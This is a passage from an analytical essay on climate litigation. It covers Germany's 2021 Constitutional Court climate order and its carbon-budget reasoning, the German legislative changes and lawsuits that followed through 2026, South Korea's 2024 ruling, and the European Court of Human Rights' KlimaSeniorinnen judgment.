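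So a generous emissions ceiling in the 2020s already helps to determine how harsh the prohibitions of the 2030s will have to be, in law as well as in practice, because the constitution will require them. The court called this an *eingriffsähnliche Vorwirkung*, which its translators rendered as an "advance interference-like effect". Suppose a fifteen-year-old in 2021 hopes to be a lorry driver at twenty-five. A ban on diesel will affect this person little if clean lorries are common by then, but it will end that career if the country has used up its emissions budget without developing them.

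This reasoning gave the German complainants standing, even though the ceilings affected nearly everyone else in the country too. The ceilings already affected them, because nobody could undo the emissions later and a complaint in 2031 might come too late. Verfassungsblog's *Intertemporal Freedom in the Historic Climate Protection Ruling* (2023), Mathias Hong's defence of the decision, compares this to a bomb that kills a whole town, and argues that it would be cynical to conclude that the bomb had not violated any individual's right to life. The complainants in Bangladesh and Nepal could not use the argument about future freedom, because future German bans will not apply to them.

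The reasoning also changed how strictly the judges could review the Act. Because they now treated the ceilings as something close to an interference with freedom, the state had to justify them in two ways. First, the Act had to be compatible with the whole constitution, including provisions that nobody can sue to enforce. The court has applied this requirement since its *Elfes* decision in the 1950s, and it allowed the judges to consider Article 20a. Second, the interference had to be proportionate. The court described fundamental rights as "intertemporal guarantees of freedom" and derived a new rule from proportionality: one generation may not consume large parts of the carbon budget while making a fairly small share of the cuts, if this would leave the next with a drastic burden and serious losses of freedom.

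*Climate Protection Act Case, Order of the First Senate* (Aust, 2022) points out that the "next generation" in this rule consists mainly of people already alive. People born later benefit through Article 20a, which the court interpreted as also requiring the state to leave nature in a condition that they can go on preserving without "radical abstinence".

Germany produces just under 2 per cent of world emissions, so the court also had to answer the objection that German cuts make little difference. The Dutch judges had answered that every tonne counts against the budget. The German judges relied more on incentives. They reasoned that no state can solve the problem alone, so each needs the others to cooperate, and a state that fails to cut its emissions gives the others a reason to do the same. Article 20a therefore obliges Germany to seek international agreements, to carry out its own cuts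 in a way that builds trust, and to act at home even if no agreement is reached. This argument might suit a danger that does not build up tonne by tonne. But it depends on other states responding to German cuts, and the court offered no evidence on how much they do.

### The budget of 6.7 gigatonnes

To judge whether the Act pushed too much of the burden past 2030, the court needed to know how much of the budget would be left by then. It started from figures the IPCC published in 2018. For a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.5°C of warming, the world could emit another 420 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide from 2018. For 2°C the figure was 1,170 gigatonnes.

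The German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel that advises the government, had turned the global budgets into a national one. It chose a limit of 1.75°C, kept the 67 per cent probability, and gave Germany a share equal to its 1.1 per cent of the world's population, which came to 6.7 gigatonnes from 2020. A rough check gives a similar figure. The midpoint of the two global figures is about 795 gigatonnes, and 1.1 per cent of that is 8.7. Subtracting the roughly 1.5 gigatonnes Germany emitted in 2018 and 2019 leaves a little over 7.

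The court then compared this budget with what the Act allowed:

| | Gigatonnes |
|---|---|
| National carbon dioxide budget from 2020 | 6.7 |
| All greenhouse gases allowed by the Act, 2020 to 2030 | About 7 |
| Part of this that is carbon dioxide (88 per cent) | A good 6 |
| Carbon dioxide budget left after 2030 | Less than 1 |

Multiplying 7 by 0.88 gives about 6.2 gigatonnes, so roughly half a gigatonne would remain. Under the Act's ceilings, Germany would still emit nearly that much carbon dioxide in 2030 alone. The court concluded that the remainder would barely last another year, although the country would still be far from neutrality.

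The court's rounding favoured the government. For the energy sector, the Act gave figures only for 2020, 2022 and 2030, and required emissions to fall as steadily as possible in between. Filling the gaps with straight lines brings the total to about 7.4 gigatonnes, of which about 6.6 would be carbon dioxide. On that count, the remaining budget would last about four months. Neither count includes land use and forestry, or Germany's share of international flights and shipping.

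The court did not treat 6.7 gigatonnes as a legal limit, because the uncertainties were too large. The IPCC allowed for an error of 400 gigatonnes in either direction just for how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Germany's 1.1 per cent share of that is 4.4 gigatonnes, about two-thirds of the national budget. It allowed further margins of 250 gigatonnes either way for past warming and for other greenhouse gases, and thawing permafrost and wetlands could reduce the global budget by up to 100 more. Sharing the budget by population was also a choice, since the Basic Law contains no formula for dividing it.

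The judges could not find that the Act had broken the constitutional limit under Article 20a, because its ceilings would nearly exhaust the estimated budget without exceeding it, and the estimate might be wrong. Under proportionality, they asked whether the Act created a serious risk of harsh restrictions after 2030, and a rough estimate was enough to answer that. The true budget might be several gigatonnes larger, which would still allow an orderly transition, but it could just as well be smaller. Because nobody could tell, parliament had to take precautions. The court cited its own 1978 decision on a nuclear reactor, under which a law that accepts a significant risk to fundamental rights may have to keep that risk to a minimum.

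The Dutch courts needed a number reliable enough to put in an order, and found one in the IPCC's range of 25 to 40 per cent. The German court could use a less certain number, because it needed only grounds for concern. Such numbers are easier to find, but they don't establish how much a government should do.

### Elections, weaker goals and uncertain evidence

Before applying Article 20a, the German Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether the article was justiciable. The article is vaguely worded and leaves the details to legislation, and some commentators had thought it merely decorative. In paragraph 206 the court explained why parliament cannot be the only body that decides what the article means. Democratic politics follows election cycles, which creates a structural risk that it will respond too slowly to long-term ecological problems. Future generations, who will be the most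 affected, have no voice in setting today's agenda. Article 20a exists to counterbalance this, and could not do so if day-to-day politics determined its whole content.

Elections are usually a reason for judges to defer to parliament, but here the court treated the electoral cycle as a reason for legal limits on parliament. This reasoning explains the purpose of a clause that elected politicians put into the constitution, but it does not show that judges may invent such a clause where a constitution has none. The court also said that translating Article 20a into temperatures and emission figures is, in principle, parliament's job.

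Under paragraph 212, new and sufficiently reliable findings may oblige parliament to adopt a stricter climate goal. If parliament wants a weaker one, it must justify this under Article 20a, unless newer research shows that warming is less harmful than people now fear. Paragraph 213 allows parliament to redefine its basic goal, but only recognisably and in a public legislative process. Until it does so, the court will hold it to the old goal, so a majority cannot abandon the Paris limits simply by passing lax emission ceilings and saying nothing about the goal.

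This part of the ruling matters most for a change of government, but how much it protects is debatable. Buser (2022), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, reads it as a principle of non-regression, under which a future parliament that weakens its emission targets must point to new evidence that climate change is less dangerous. The order does not go quite so far. It says that parliament needs no further justification if it has such evidence, but not that every other justification would fail. The court also gave constitutional status only to the temperature goal. It said that missing the 55 per cent target for 2030 would not in itself be unconstitutional, because that figure does not fully define the constitutional goal. A new majority might therefore loosen the yearly ceilings while keeping the Paris limits, and the judges would have to use the uncertain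 carbon budget again to decide whether it had gone too far.

In paragraph 229 the court held that if the causes of environmental damage are uncertain, Article 20a places a special duty of care on parliament, partly for the benefit of future generations. Parliament must take account of mere indications that serious or irreversible harm is possible, as long as they are sufficiently reliable. The IPCC's estimates passed this test because the panel reviews the published research, states its confidence in each finding, discloses disagreements and submits its drafts to independent experts. A warning from a single scientist would presumably carry less weight.

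The duty is to take account of the evidence, so a government can no longer answer such a warning by saying the science isn't settled. But a parliament can take account of the evidence and still decide to run a risk. The Act met this duty even though its ceilings nearly exhausted the estimated budget.

### What parliament had to do by the end of 2022

The order was modest. The court declared the ceilings incompatible with fundamental rights only to the extent that the Act lacked adequate rules for the years after 2030, and gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to supply them. It did not require deeper cuts before 2030 or any particular cut afterwards. The existing ceilings stayed in force. German courts normally strike down an unconstitutional provision, but Minnerop explains that they can leave it in place if removing it would take the country even further from what the constitution requires.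 Without the ceilings, the Act would have set no binding yearly limits.

According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), a single new plan in 2025 was not enough. The law would at least have to say how often the government must draw up further plans. Even the 2025 plan might come too late, and the Act did not ensure that any plan would reach far enough into the future. Parliament also had to make the essential decisions itself, either by setting the yearly emission amounts or by giving ministers detailed criteria for them. Its silent consent to an ordinance could not replace a public debate.

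The judges thought that early rules would protect freedom by giving people time to adjust. If a carmaker knows in 2022 that transport will have very small emission allowances from a certain year, it has a reason to develop alternatives. People can take the limit into account when they choose a career or decide where to live. By the time it takes effect, it may restrict them little. The court wanted plans made in stages, each early and detailed enough for people to act on. It did not insist on a figure for every year up to 2050, since nobody can predict technology that far ahead and fixing a path too early might waste opportunities.

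The order allowed Germany to keep its old target for 2030, but Parliament soon went further than the order required.

### Objections to the doctrine

An obvious criticism of the ruling is that its remedy falls short of its reasoning. Minnerop asks how a timetable for the years after 2030 could make up for a carbon budget that the country will largely have used by then, since the timetable restores none of it. The court would reply that lost freedom depends on the available alternatives as well as on the remaining tonnes, and that early planning produces alternatives. This is reasonable, but less convincing if the budget is as small as the Advisory Council thought, because no plan made in 2022 could get a whole economy to neutrality by about 2031.

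Buser thinks the court's reasoning is circular. The court says that generations must share the burden fairly, but to judge what is fair it would need to know the size of the national carbon budget, which it says it cannot know. On this view, the doctrine has mostly symbolic value. That is too harsh, since the court found a violation and made parliament legislate. But Buser is right that the judges gave themselves no way to determine when a reduction path is too steep. If a parliament announced well in advance that emissions would fall abruptly after 2030, the court would struggle to explain what was wrong with that plan.

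Politics may supply some of the discipline that the doctrine lacks, and Buser suggests that the judges may have expected this. If parliament had kept its old 2030 target and published a path to neutrality, industry and voters would have seen the sudden drop in emissions required after 2030. It would have been easier to start cutting sooner.

Buser would prefer a stricter legal test, under which the state would have to show that its policy is very likely to avoid tipping points, the thresholds beyond which ice sheets, permafrost and other parts of the climate system may change abruptly and irreversibly. That means aiming to keep warming close to 1.5°C. Germany could then claim no more of the global carbon budget than its share of world population, which Buser considers the least demanding formula for a rich country that is still compatible with the Paris Agreement. By a rough calculation,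 Germany's 1.1 per cent of the 420 gigatonnes for 1.5°C is about 4.6 gigatonnes from 2018, and it had used about 1.5 of those by 2020. About 3 gigatonnes would have remained, half of what the Act allowed by 2030, so the ceilings themselves would probably have been unconstitutional under Buser's test.

Buser's claim that judges could do this without setting climate goals themselves is only partly convincing, because someone has to decide how likely "very likely" is and which formula is fair, and small differences in either change the result by gigatonnes. Buser's criticism of how the court handled uncertainty is stronger. When the judges considered the duty to protect life, they treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to give parliament more discretion. The possibility of crossing a tipping point is surely a reason for more caution, and the same judges said something close to that under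 Article 20a. They never fully reconciled the two positions in the order.

Minnerop also objects that the court turned the carbon budget into a "freedom budget", protecting young people's future opportunity to emit while paying much less attention to how emissions would affect their health. Minnerop cites an estimate of 20,200 heat-related deaths among older people in Germany in 2018. Taken alone, the argument from freedom would even allow parliament to ease restrictions on people in the 2030s by accepting more warming, because a higher temperature limit comes with a larger carbon budget. Only the separate duty to protect the climate, which requires parliament to justify weaker goals, constrains that choice.

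Hong argues in Verfassungsblog that future bans threaten freedom only because the constitution will require the state to protect life and the climate. The right to future freedom therefore presupposes those duties and does not compete with them. This account of the doctrine is convincing, but it also means that the doctrine is only as strong as the duties, which the court reviews much more leniently.

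Others suspect that the judges invented the right because the established one had failed to produce the result they wanted. Minnerop, who mostly admires the decision, calls it creative judicial reasoning and notes that only the "advance interference-like effect" allowed the court to apply its strict test. Hong concedes that the right is new but denies that it is a duty to protect under another name. A duty to protect requires the state to shield people from floods and heat, while the new right shields them from the drastic bans the state will otherwise have to impose. In Hong's view, the constitution may contain a right even if judges discover it late.

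Although the distinction is real, in practice parliament has to act now to prevent later harm in both cases. The new right does not make the old, lenient test redundant, because the right depends on unusual facts. There must be a finite quantity that present law allows people to use up, the loss must be irreversible, and the constitution must require restrictions when the quantity runs out. The court has since kept the right within those bounds, refusing to apply it to the climate laws of individual German states or to the lack of a motorway speed limit.

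Aust is troubled less by the ruling's novelty than by its vagueness, since the judges never quite said which fundamental right the Act had violated and relied instead on the very broad freedom of action. Aust also considers whether the duty to cooperate internationally might extend to nuclear security, migration or pandemics, where acting only at the national level is also second best. The Basic Law's general openness to international law somewhat supports this idea. But the court tied its reasoning to Article 20a, which protects the natural foundations of life and animals, and Aust advises against drawing sweeping conclusions from it.

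## What later governments did with the German ruling, and with a similar one in South Korea

Three coalitions have governed Germany since the 2021 order. Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, which had passed the defective Act in 2019, repaired it. Olaf Scholz's coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats loosened it in 2024. Since May 2025 Friedrich Merz has led another coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, which has kept the targets but repealed some of the rules meant to meet them.

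| | 2019 Act | Merkel coalition, after the ruling | Scholz coalition | Merz coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in emissions by 2030 | 55% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Cut by 2040 | None set | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Greenhouse gas neutrality | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| Yearly ceilings for each sector | Binding | Binding | Not binding since July 2024 | Not binding |
| Rule that new heating must be 65% renewable | No | No | Yes | Repealed in July 2026 |

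### New targets within three months

Parliament had until the end of 2022 to add rules for the years after 2030. According to International IDEA's *Neubauer et al. v Germany (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021)*, it amended the Act on 24 June 2021, three months after the judges signed the order and eight weeks after they published it. The amendment added a target of 88 per cent for 2040. It also raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent and brought neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

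The court had not asked for a tougher 2030 target. Ministers welcomed the ruling in public, and the environment minister saw it as a way to build support for deeper cuts. A federal election was also due that September. The government that lost the case also corrected the law, so how quickly it did so is weak evidence of how a less willing successor would have behaved.

The 65 per cent target also has weaker legal protection than the ruling's fame suggests, because it is set in an ordinary statute and only the Paris temperature limits have constitutional rank. It has survived two changes of government, but partly because both new coalitions chose to keep it.

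### The 2024 amendment and the complaints against it

Under the original Act, a ministry had to propose an emergency programme if its sector exceeded its yearly emissions ceiling. Transport exceeded its ceiling most often. An amendment dated 15 July 2024 ended this requirement. The government now has to act only if total emissions from all sectors are projected to exceed the combined yearly limits two years running.

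There is a case for this, because cutting a tonne of emissions from power stations helps the climate as much as cutting a tonne from road transport, and it may cost less. But no single minister now has to answer for a shortfall, and quick cuts in one sector can hide years of delay in another.

Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), an environmental group that often sues, completed a constitutional complaint the next day. Others followed in September. The Council of Experts on Climate Change (Expertenrat für Klimafragen), a statutory advisory body, lists four pending cases in its *Stellungnahme des Expertenrats für Klimafragen zu den Verfassungsbeschwerden* (2025). DUH brought one with young people from the 2021 case, and the Bund für Umwelt und Naturschutz Deutschland (BUND), another environmental association, brought one with a solar energy group. The other two come from Greenpeace and the development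 organisation Germanwatch, and Greenpeace's *Zukunftsklage* (2024) counts 54,584 co-complainants. One concerns the amendment, and the other parliament's failure to pass adequate measures, above all for transport.

The complainants argue that removing the binding sector limits recreates the defect the court found in 2021 (Wegener 2026, *Recent Developments in German Environmental Policy and Law (2025–2026)*). The parallel is not exact, because the 2019 Act had almost no provisions for the years after 2030, while the amended Act still has national targets for 2030, 2040 and 2045. So the complainants have to show that emissions cuts will in practice be delayed until after 2030 because the mechanism for correcting a shortfall has become too weak. BUND's lawyers, Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2026), made that argument in a May 2026 brief. It depends on predictions about how ministries will behave, which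 judges find harder to assess than a gap in a statute.

In August 2025 the Constitutional Court invited the government, parliament and several expert bodies to comment. The government defended the amendment that December. Wegener reports that the German Advisory Council on the Environment, whose carbon budget the court had used in 2021, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research found substantial deficiencies in the amendment. The court had set no hearing date by May 2026, and the complainants were still filing briefs in July. No decision is known as of early December 2026.

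The delay hurts the complainants more than it hurts the government. Deutsche Umwelthilfe (2024) pointed out in its complaint that the first case took more than four years from filing to the deadline the court set for parliament. A case about emissions before 2030 can lose much of its value in that time even if it succeeds, and more than two of the years in dispute have already passed.

### The Federal Administrative Court and the missing 200 million tonnes

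While the constitutional cases waited, environmental groups won more in the administrative courts, relying on the Climate Change Act itself. In November 2023 the Higher Administrative Court of Berlin-Brandenburg ordered the government to adopt emergency programmes for transport and buildings. Parliament's 2024 amendment then abolished the rule behind that order. In *Antrag auf Beschluss eines Sofortprogramms gemäß Bundes-Klimaschutzgesetz* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2025), the Federal Administrative Court suspended BUND's case in March 2025 until the Constitutional Court decides the association's complaint. If the Constitutional Court strikes down the amendment, the old duty might revive, but for now the 2023 order is stalled.

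A second case, over the government's climate action programme, got further. The Act requires the government to adopt such a programme, listing the measures it will take to reach the targets. DUH sued over the one that the Scholz government adopted in October 2023, and in May 2024 the court in Berlin ordered the government to add measures for individual sectors and for the national 2030 target. The government appealed, and two months later the amendment removed the basis for the sector part. Both sides agreed to drop that part, so the judgment on it lost its effect.

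The rest survived, and on 29 January 2026, in *Klage auf Ergänzung des Klimaschutzprogramms 2023* (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2026), the federal judges held that the national targets bind the government and that a programme must contain every measure needed to reach them. The 2023 programme failed because, by the government's own figures, its measures would save only 900 million tonnes of greenhouse gases of the 1,100 million required by the 2030 target. The lower court had also found some forecasts methodologically weak and some assumptions unrealistic.

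The government could not rely on what companies, citizens, the German states or other EU countries might do to fill the gap. It had to add enough measures to secure a cut in emissions of at least 65 per cent by 2030, but it could choose those measures freely and replace existing ones.

Under the Act, yearly emission limits create no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The judges read this as applying to citizens and companies. DUH could still sue as a recognised environmental association, because the German targets also help carry out EU climate law, and EU law guarantees such associations access to court. The judges also set aside a German procedural condition that might have defeated the claim. A German parliamentary majority therefore could not stop these lawsuits just by amending its own procedural rules. It could still weaken the targets, but would have to meet the Constitutional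 Court's conditions for lowering climate goals.

In *Netto Null als Dogma*, the Marburg law professor Müller-Franken accuses the courts of ignoring growth and social peace. The complaint seems to be aimed at the wrong institution, because the administrative judges applied a target that parliament had written. Parliament is free to weigh growth against that target when it writes the next one.

The day after the judgment, the Merz government's environment minister told parliament that the court had criticised a programme from the previous minister's time, but that the present government was responsible for putting it right. A federal government bulletin (Bundesregierung, 2026) also records that the minister, replying to a Christian Democratic colleague, called the colleague's arguments legitimate but said the government had a clear legal framework.

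The cabinet adopted a new programme on 25 March 2026, according to a government letter to the upper house (Bundesregierung 2026). That was the last day the Act allowed. Wegener counts 67 measures, plus 23 for forests and other land, with €8 billion from the federal budget and an expected emissions cut of 27.1 million tonnes in 2030. If the cuts grew evenly from 2027, they would total about 68 million tonnes by the end of 2030. That looks small beside the court's gap of 200 million tonnes, although the two figures are not exactly comparable because the court's came from an older programme and older projections.

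On the day of the cabinet's decision, the Council of Experts said that the programme needed improving to comply with the Act, as opposition members noted in a question to the Bundestag. The experts added that changes the government had already announced, such as a weaker heating law, would reduce the programme's effect further. According to Wegener, the Federal Environment Agency's projections that month showed the gap to the 2030 and 2040 targets growing.

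If DUH thinks the new programme also falls short, it will probably have to bring a new lawsuit, because the Bundesverwaltungsgericht said that whoever enforces its judgment may not examine whether the forecasts in a revised programme are sound. The last lawsuit ended more than two years after the government adopted the programme at issue, and that programme remained in force for another eight weeks. The court also remarked that a government faces no sanction for adopting its programme late.

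So the targets and the measures have different legal protection. The constitution makes it hard for a government to abandon the climate goal openly. The duty to plan enough measures comes mostly from the Climate Change Act, which an ordinary majority has already amended once while a case was under way.

### Heating, gas plants and carbon storage

The coalition agreement of April 2025 confirmed all the targets in the Act. The new government then changed several of the laws meant to meet those targets, starting with the heating law.

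From 2024 the Scholz coalition's law required new heating systems to run on at least 65 per cent renewable energy. The law that replaced it at the end of July 2026 drops this requirement and allows new oil and gas boilers, even in new buildings (Kirchner (2026), in *Verfassungsklage gegen das schwarz-rote Heizungsgesetz*). It also removes a ban on running fossil boilers that would have started in 2045. Instead, suppliers must blend in a rising share of "green" gas or oil from 2029, starting at 10 per cent according to the coalition's outline. Wegener reports wide doubt that there will be enough of these fuels.

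The Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute, had estimated that the abolished requirement would save about 30 million tonnes between 2024 and 2030. The government had no figure of its own when it announced the change. Asked in parliament, it replied on 7 April that it could estimate the effect only once the new rules were written (Bundesregierung, 2026). It had adopted its programme for closing the emissions gap less than two weeks earlier.

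DUH and four young tenants took the heating law to the Constitutional Court at the end of September. On 30 November BUND filed a wider complaint against three laws, as Jendrischik (2026), in *Verfassungsbeschwerde gegen CCS-Gesetz*, reports. Its fellow complainants include the energy researcher Volker Quaschning, who had also been part of the case that led to the 2021 order, and three Leipzig schoolchildren aged twelve to fifteen. Besides the heating law, they challenge:

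- the carbon storage law of November 2025, which lets almost every industry capture carbon dioxide and store it underground, and exempts only domestic coal plants
- the power plant law of July 2026, under which gas plants with a fifteen-year subsidy need not be climate-neutral until 2045 and may use carbon storage to get there. The previous government's draft would have made new gas plants switch fully to hydrogen by their eighth year.

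Greenpeace and Germanwatch instead used their pending cases. In a July 2026 brief, their law firm, Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026), added the heating law to both cases as an example of what the weaker Act permits and as further evidence that parliament is doing too little. This spares them the wait for a new case to be heard, but their success may depend on whether the judges want to discuss individual laws at all.

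All these complaints build on the 2021 order. BUND relies on Article 20a's duty to protect the climate and on the freedom rights that the court extended into the future. Its lawyer Franziska Heß said the aim was to show, for the first time, that a retreat from phasing out fossil fuels affects individuals' freedom in concrete ways. Rechtsanwälte Günther (2026) made the argument most fully in an earlier brief, filed in March for Greenpeace and Germanwatch. The brief relies on the court's statements that the state may not push emission cuts one-sidedly into the future (paragraph 183), that restrictions become more urgent as the carbon budget shrinks (paragraph 187) and that the state may exceed the temperature limit only under narrow conditions (paragraph 198).

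The brief then cites the Advisory Council's latest estimate that Germany has already used its whole share of the budget for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. On the same estimate, its share for a 67 per cent chance of staying within 1.75°C would last until 2033 if emissions fell in a straight line. The lawyers conclude that the time has come for the emergency stop the court feared. They argue that the state must now justify every failure to cut emissions under a strict test of proportionality, keep at least to the path in the Act, and not weaken any existing measure.

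The lawyers partly concede a difficulty with this argument. The 2021 doctrine was about sharing the remaining budget fairly, which the court cannot require once the budget is used up. They answer that the burden of cutting emissions still has to be divided between now and later. That is true, but the court would have to restate its doctrine to say so. It would also have to adopt 1.5°C as the limit, because under the 1.75°C figure it used in 2021, the emergency stop is still several years away.

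The demand that no measure may be weakened goes too far, since it would stop a new government from replacing a clumsy rule with a better one. The Federal Administrative Court takes a more workable approach, which lets a government exchange one measure for another provided the total is still enough. According to the complainants, the federal government rejects constitutional responsibility at this level and insists on wide discretion. The 2021 order gives that position some support, because the judges knew that existing measures would miss the 2030 target by a few percentage points and did not object.

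Of the three laws, the heating law seems to fit the doctrine best. A gas boiler lasts about twenty years, so one installed in 2027 may still work in 2045, when Germany is meant to be climate-neutral. Parliament would then have to make people scrap working boilers or find another way to deal with the emissions. It has just removed the rule that gave people warning of this, and the court's reasoning in 2021 was largely about giving such warning. The gas plants raise a similar problem. The complaint about carbon storage is harder to fit to the doctrine, because storage that works keeps carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere. The complainants must therefore show that it will fail or prolong fossil fuel use.

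The court has not decided any of this. Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), examined constitutional doubts about the draft heating law and left open how the judges would assess them. The complainants have a procedural reason to challenge statutes rather than programmes. In February 2025 the Constitutional Court refused to hear a complaint against the 2023 climate programme because the complainants had to try other courts first.

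Parliament also amended the constitution in 2025. The new Article 143h allows a €500 billion investment fund and mentions the goal of climate neutrality. BUND's lawyers, Baumann Rechtsanwälte (2025), warned the court that this mention could cause misunderstandings as well as help. The article permits spending, which is much weaker than a duty to cut emissions.

Activists also tried and failed to apply the 2021 doctrine to companies. In March 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, rejected demands that two carmakers stop selling new combustion-engine cars after October 2030. It accepted that future climate restrictions would interfere with personal freedom. But Wegener explains that no law gives an individual carmaker a share of the carbon budget, so the judges could not find that either company had exceeded its share. Parliament can create such limits for companies, but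 the 2021 order binds only the state.

### South Korea: the same gap, a different legal route

On 29 August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court decided a group of climate complaints. Teenagers had filed the first in March 2020. One claimant in a later complaint was still in the womb when lawyers filed it in 2022.

The Korean law had almost the same gap as the German one. It set a target for 2030 and aimed for carbon neutrality in 2050, but contained no figures for 2031 to 2049. The judges unanimously held that this gap was unconstitutional. They left in place the 2030 target, a cut of 40 per cent from 2018 levels.

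The South Korean judges based their ruling on the state's duty to protect, an argument that had failed in Germany. They held that the state had given people's constitutional right to a healthy environment less than the minimum protection it requires, because a law that sets no emissions targets for nineteen years shifts an excessive burden onto the future. They added that the legislature must settle such important matters itself. The Korean reasoning is simpler than the German because it does not depend on predicting future bans.

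The court gave the National Assembly until 28 February 2026 to amend the provision and kept it in force until then. Under Korean law, such a provision normally lapses if the legislature misses the deadline. This is a risky way to apply pressure because the provision also contains the legal basis for the 2030 target, so if the legislature did nothing, South Korea could end up with less climate law than before.

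South Korea's presidency changed hands between the court's ruling and the government's new climate target. Yoon Suk-yeol, a conservative, declared martial law in December 2024, and the same Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the election in June 2025, and in November his government set a target of cutting emissions to 53 to 61 per cent below 2018 levels by 2035. South Korea is a weaker test than Germany of whether such a ruling outlasts a change of government, because Lee's party was friendlier to climate policy than Yoon's.

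The 2035 target also covered only part of what the court had asked for. It was a range set by the executive, and it did not cover the fourteen years from 2036 to 2049. By the end of 2025, two months before the deadline, Korea's new executive had acted on a ruling against its predecessor, but the Assembly had not yet amended the law to add the missing years.

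## The European Court of Human Rights and the International Court of Justice

Judges in the Netherlands, Germany and South Korea ruled against their own governments in climate cases. On 9 April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, ruled against Switzerland. Boillet and Blattner, in *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (2026), call this the first binding international judgment to find a state in breach of its climate obligations. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the main court of the United Nations, gave its opinion on every state's climate obligations.

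Neither court can strike down a national law or punish a minister for contempt. A government that disagrees with them therefore has more room to resist than the Dutch government had after *Urgenda*, an earlier national case that relied on the European Convention on Human Rights.

### Why the association could sue and the women could not

The Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz, an association of more than 2,000 older women, brought the Swiss case together with four women who were aged 78 to 89 when they applied. They argued that heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women and that Switzerland was doing too little to limit warming. In 2016 they had first asked the federal authorities to act. The Swiss courts never examined whether the climate policy was adequate. In 2020 the Federal Supreme Court said that climate change did not yet affect the women intensely enough, because there was still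 time to keep warming well below 2°C.

Only a victim of a breach can complain to the European Court of Human Rights. The rule is meant to exclude the *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that anyone may bring in the general interest, but it is hard to apply to climate change because nearly everyone is affected to some degree. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the court therefore set two conditions for individuals. Climate change must expose the person to serious harm at a high intensity, and there must be a pressing need to protect that person individually because no reasonable measures exist to reduce the harm. The court called this threshold especially high.

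The four women did not meet the threshold for victim status. The court accepted that heatwaves had affected their health and daily lives, but they had not shown that they suffered from a critical condition that Switzerland's adaptation measures, or reasonable precautions of their own, could not relieve. On this view, an old woman who can protect herself by staying indoors with the blinds down is not a victim, even if she has to do so throughout every July.

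The association had an easier test. It had to be lawfully established, have a stated purpose that included defending the human rights of its members or other affected people, and be genuinely qualified to represent them. Its members did not have to be victims themselves. The court therefore heard the association's complaint but refused to hear the same complaint from four individuals, even though heat could affect them directly.

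The judges did this because climate policy affects whole populations, and associations can pool the evidence and money that a case about it needs. Requiring cases to come through associations also keeps out thousands of nearly identical complaints. The arrangement is still awkward, because the Court allows something close to a lawsuit in the general interest while insisting that the Convention forbids one. It has already shaped national practice, as when the Hague District Court used much the same reasoning to admit Greenpeace's claim but not the residents' claims in the Bonaire case.

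### What a state must now do under Article 8

Sixteen of the seventeen judges found a breach of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life. They held that it gives people a right to effective protection by the state from serious effects of climate change on their lives, health, well-being and quality of life. States must cut emissions substantially and progressively, with a view to reaching neutrality within about three decades. More specifically, the court examines whether a state has:

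- set a date for reaching carbon neutrality, along with a carbon budget for the years until then or an equivalent way of quantifying future emissions
- set interim targets and pathways that could in principle achieve the overall goal
- provided evidence of whether it is meeting those targets
- kept the targets up to date, using the best available evidence
- acted in good time and consistently when making and carrying out the necessary laws.

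A state that falls short on one point does not automatically breach the Convention, since the court assesses the policy as a whole. States have little discretion over whether to commit to fighting climate change and set the goals this requires, but they have wide discretion over how to reach those goals. For example, a government can choose between a carbon tax and a ban on oil heating.

Switzerland failed on several points. Its law had required a 20 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2020, below the 25 to 40 per cent range that the Dutch judges had used, and the country missed even that target. Voters then rejected a stricter law in a June 2021 referendum, leaving Switzerland without adequate rules for the rest of the decade. A new framework law aimed for climate neutrality by 2050, but most of the measures for 2025 to 2030 were still missing, and nobody had calculated a national carbon budget.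 The government said that no established method for doing so existed. The judges were not persuaded, and cited an estimate that Swiss plans would use more than an equal per-person share of the remaining global carbon budget.

The case tested democratic legitimacy more sharply than the Dutch or German ones because Swiss voters had rejected the law in a referendum. The court answered that democracy is more than the will of the majority and includes judicial review of whether the state respects human rights. This is the standard answer, but it leaves open how a government can comply when voters refuse.

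The ruling is milder than *Urgenda* in one important respect. The Dutch judges told the state what percentage to achieve, whereas the Strasbourg judges required Switzerland to have figures but did not choose them, and declined to prescribe any particular measure. Reich, in *Human rights as procedural due process in climate mitigation policies*, reads the duty as mainly procedural. That is largely right, since four of the five points concern how a state plans, checks and revises its policy. But the requirement to reach neutrality within about three decades goes beyond procedure, because a state could follow a flawless procedure and still miss the target.

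The lone dissenter on Article 8, the British judge Tim Eicke, thought the majority had created a new right with no basis in the Convention. He also feared that disputes over whether a country's rules were good enough would distract its officials from making them.

### What the court said about future generations

According to FTB Chambers' *Positive Obligations, Standing, and Victim Status in Klimaseniorinnen v Switzerland*, the association's founders set it up to act for its members, the general public and future generations. The court did not accept future generations as rights-holders, saying that a state's Convention obligations extend to people now alive who are within its jurisdiction.

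The judges still took future generations into account. They observed that people born later will probably bear a growing burden from present failures but cannot take part in present decisions. This increases the risk that short-term interests will prevail in politics and, in the court's view, strengthens the justification for judicial review. The German Constitutional Court had argued similarly from Article 20a. The Convention has no such clause, so the Strasbourg judges relied on a general argument about democracy.

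Future generations also affected the content of the duty. The court said that states must act immediately and set interim targets, partly to avoid placing a disproportionate burden on future generations. A promise of neutrality at a distant date is therefore insufficient, even if everyone now alive would be content with it. In practice, however, a case still needs a living claimant or an association acting for living people, as in Germany.

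### Why the Portuguese children lost

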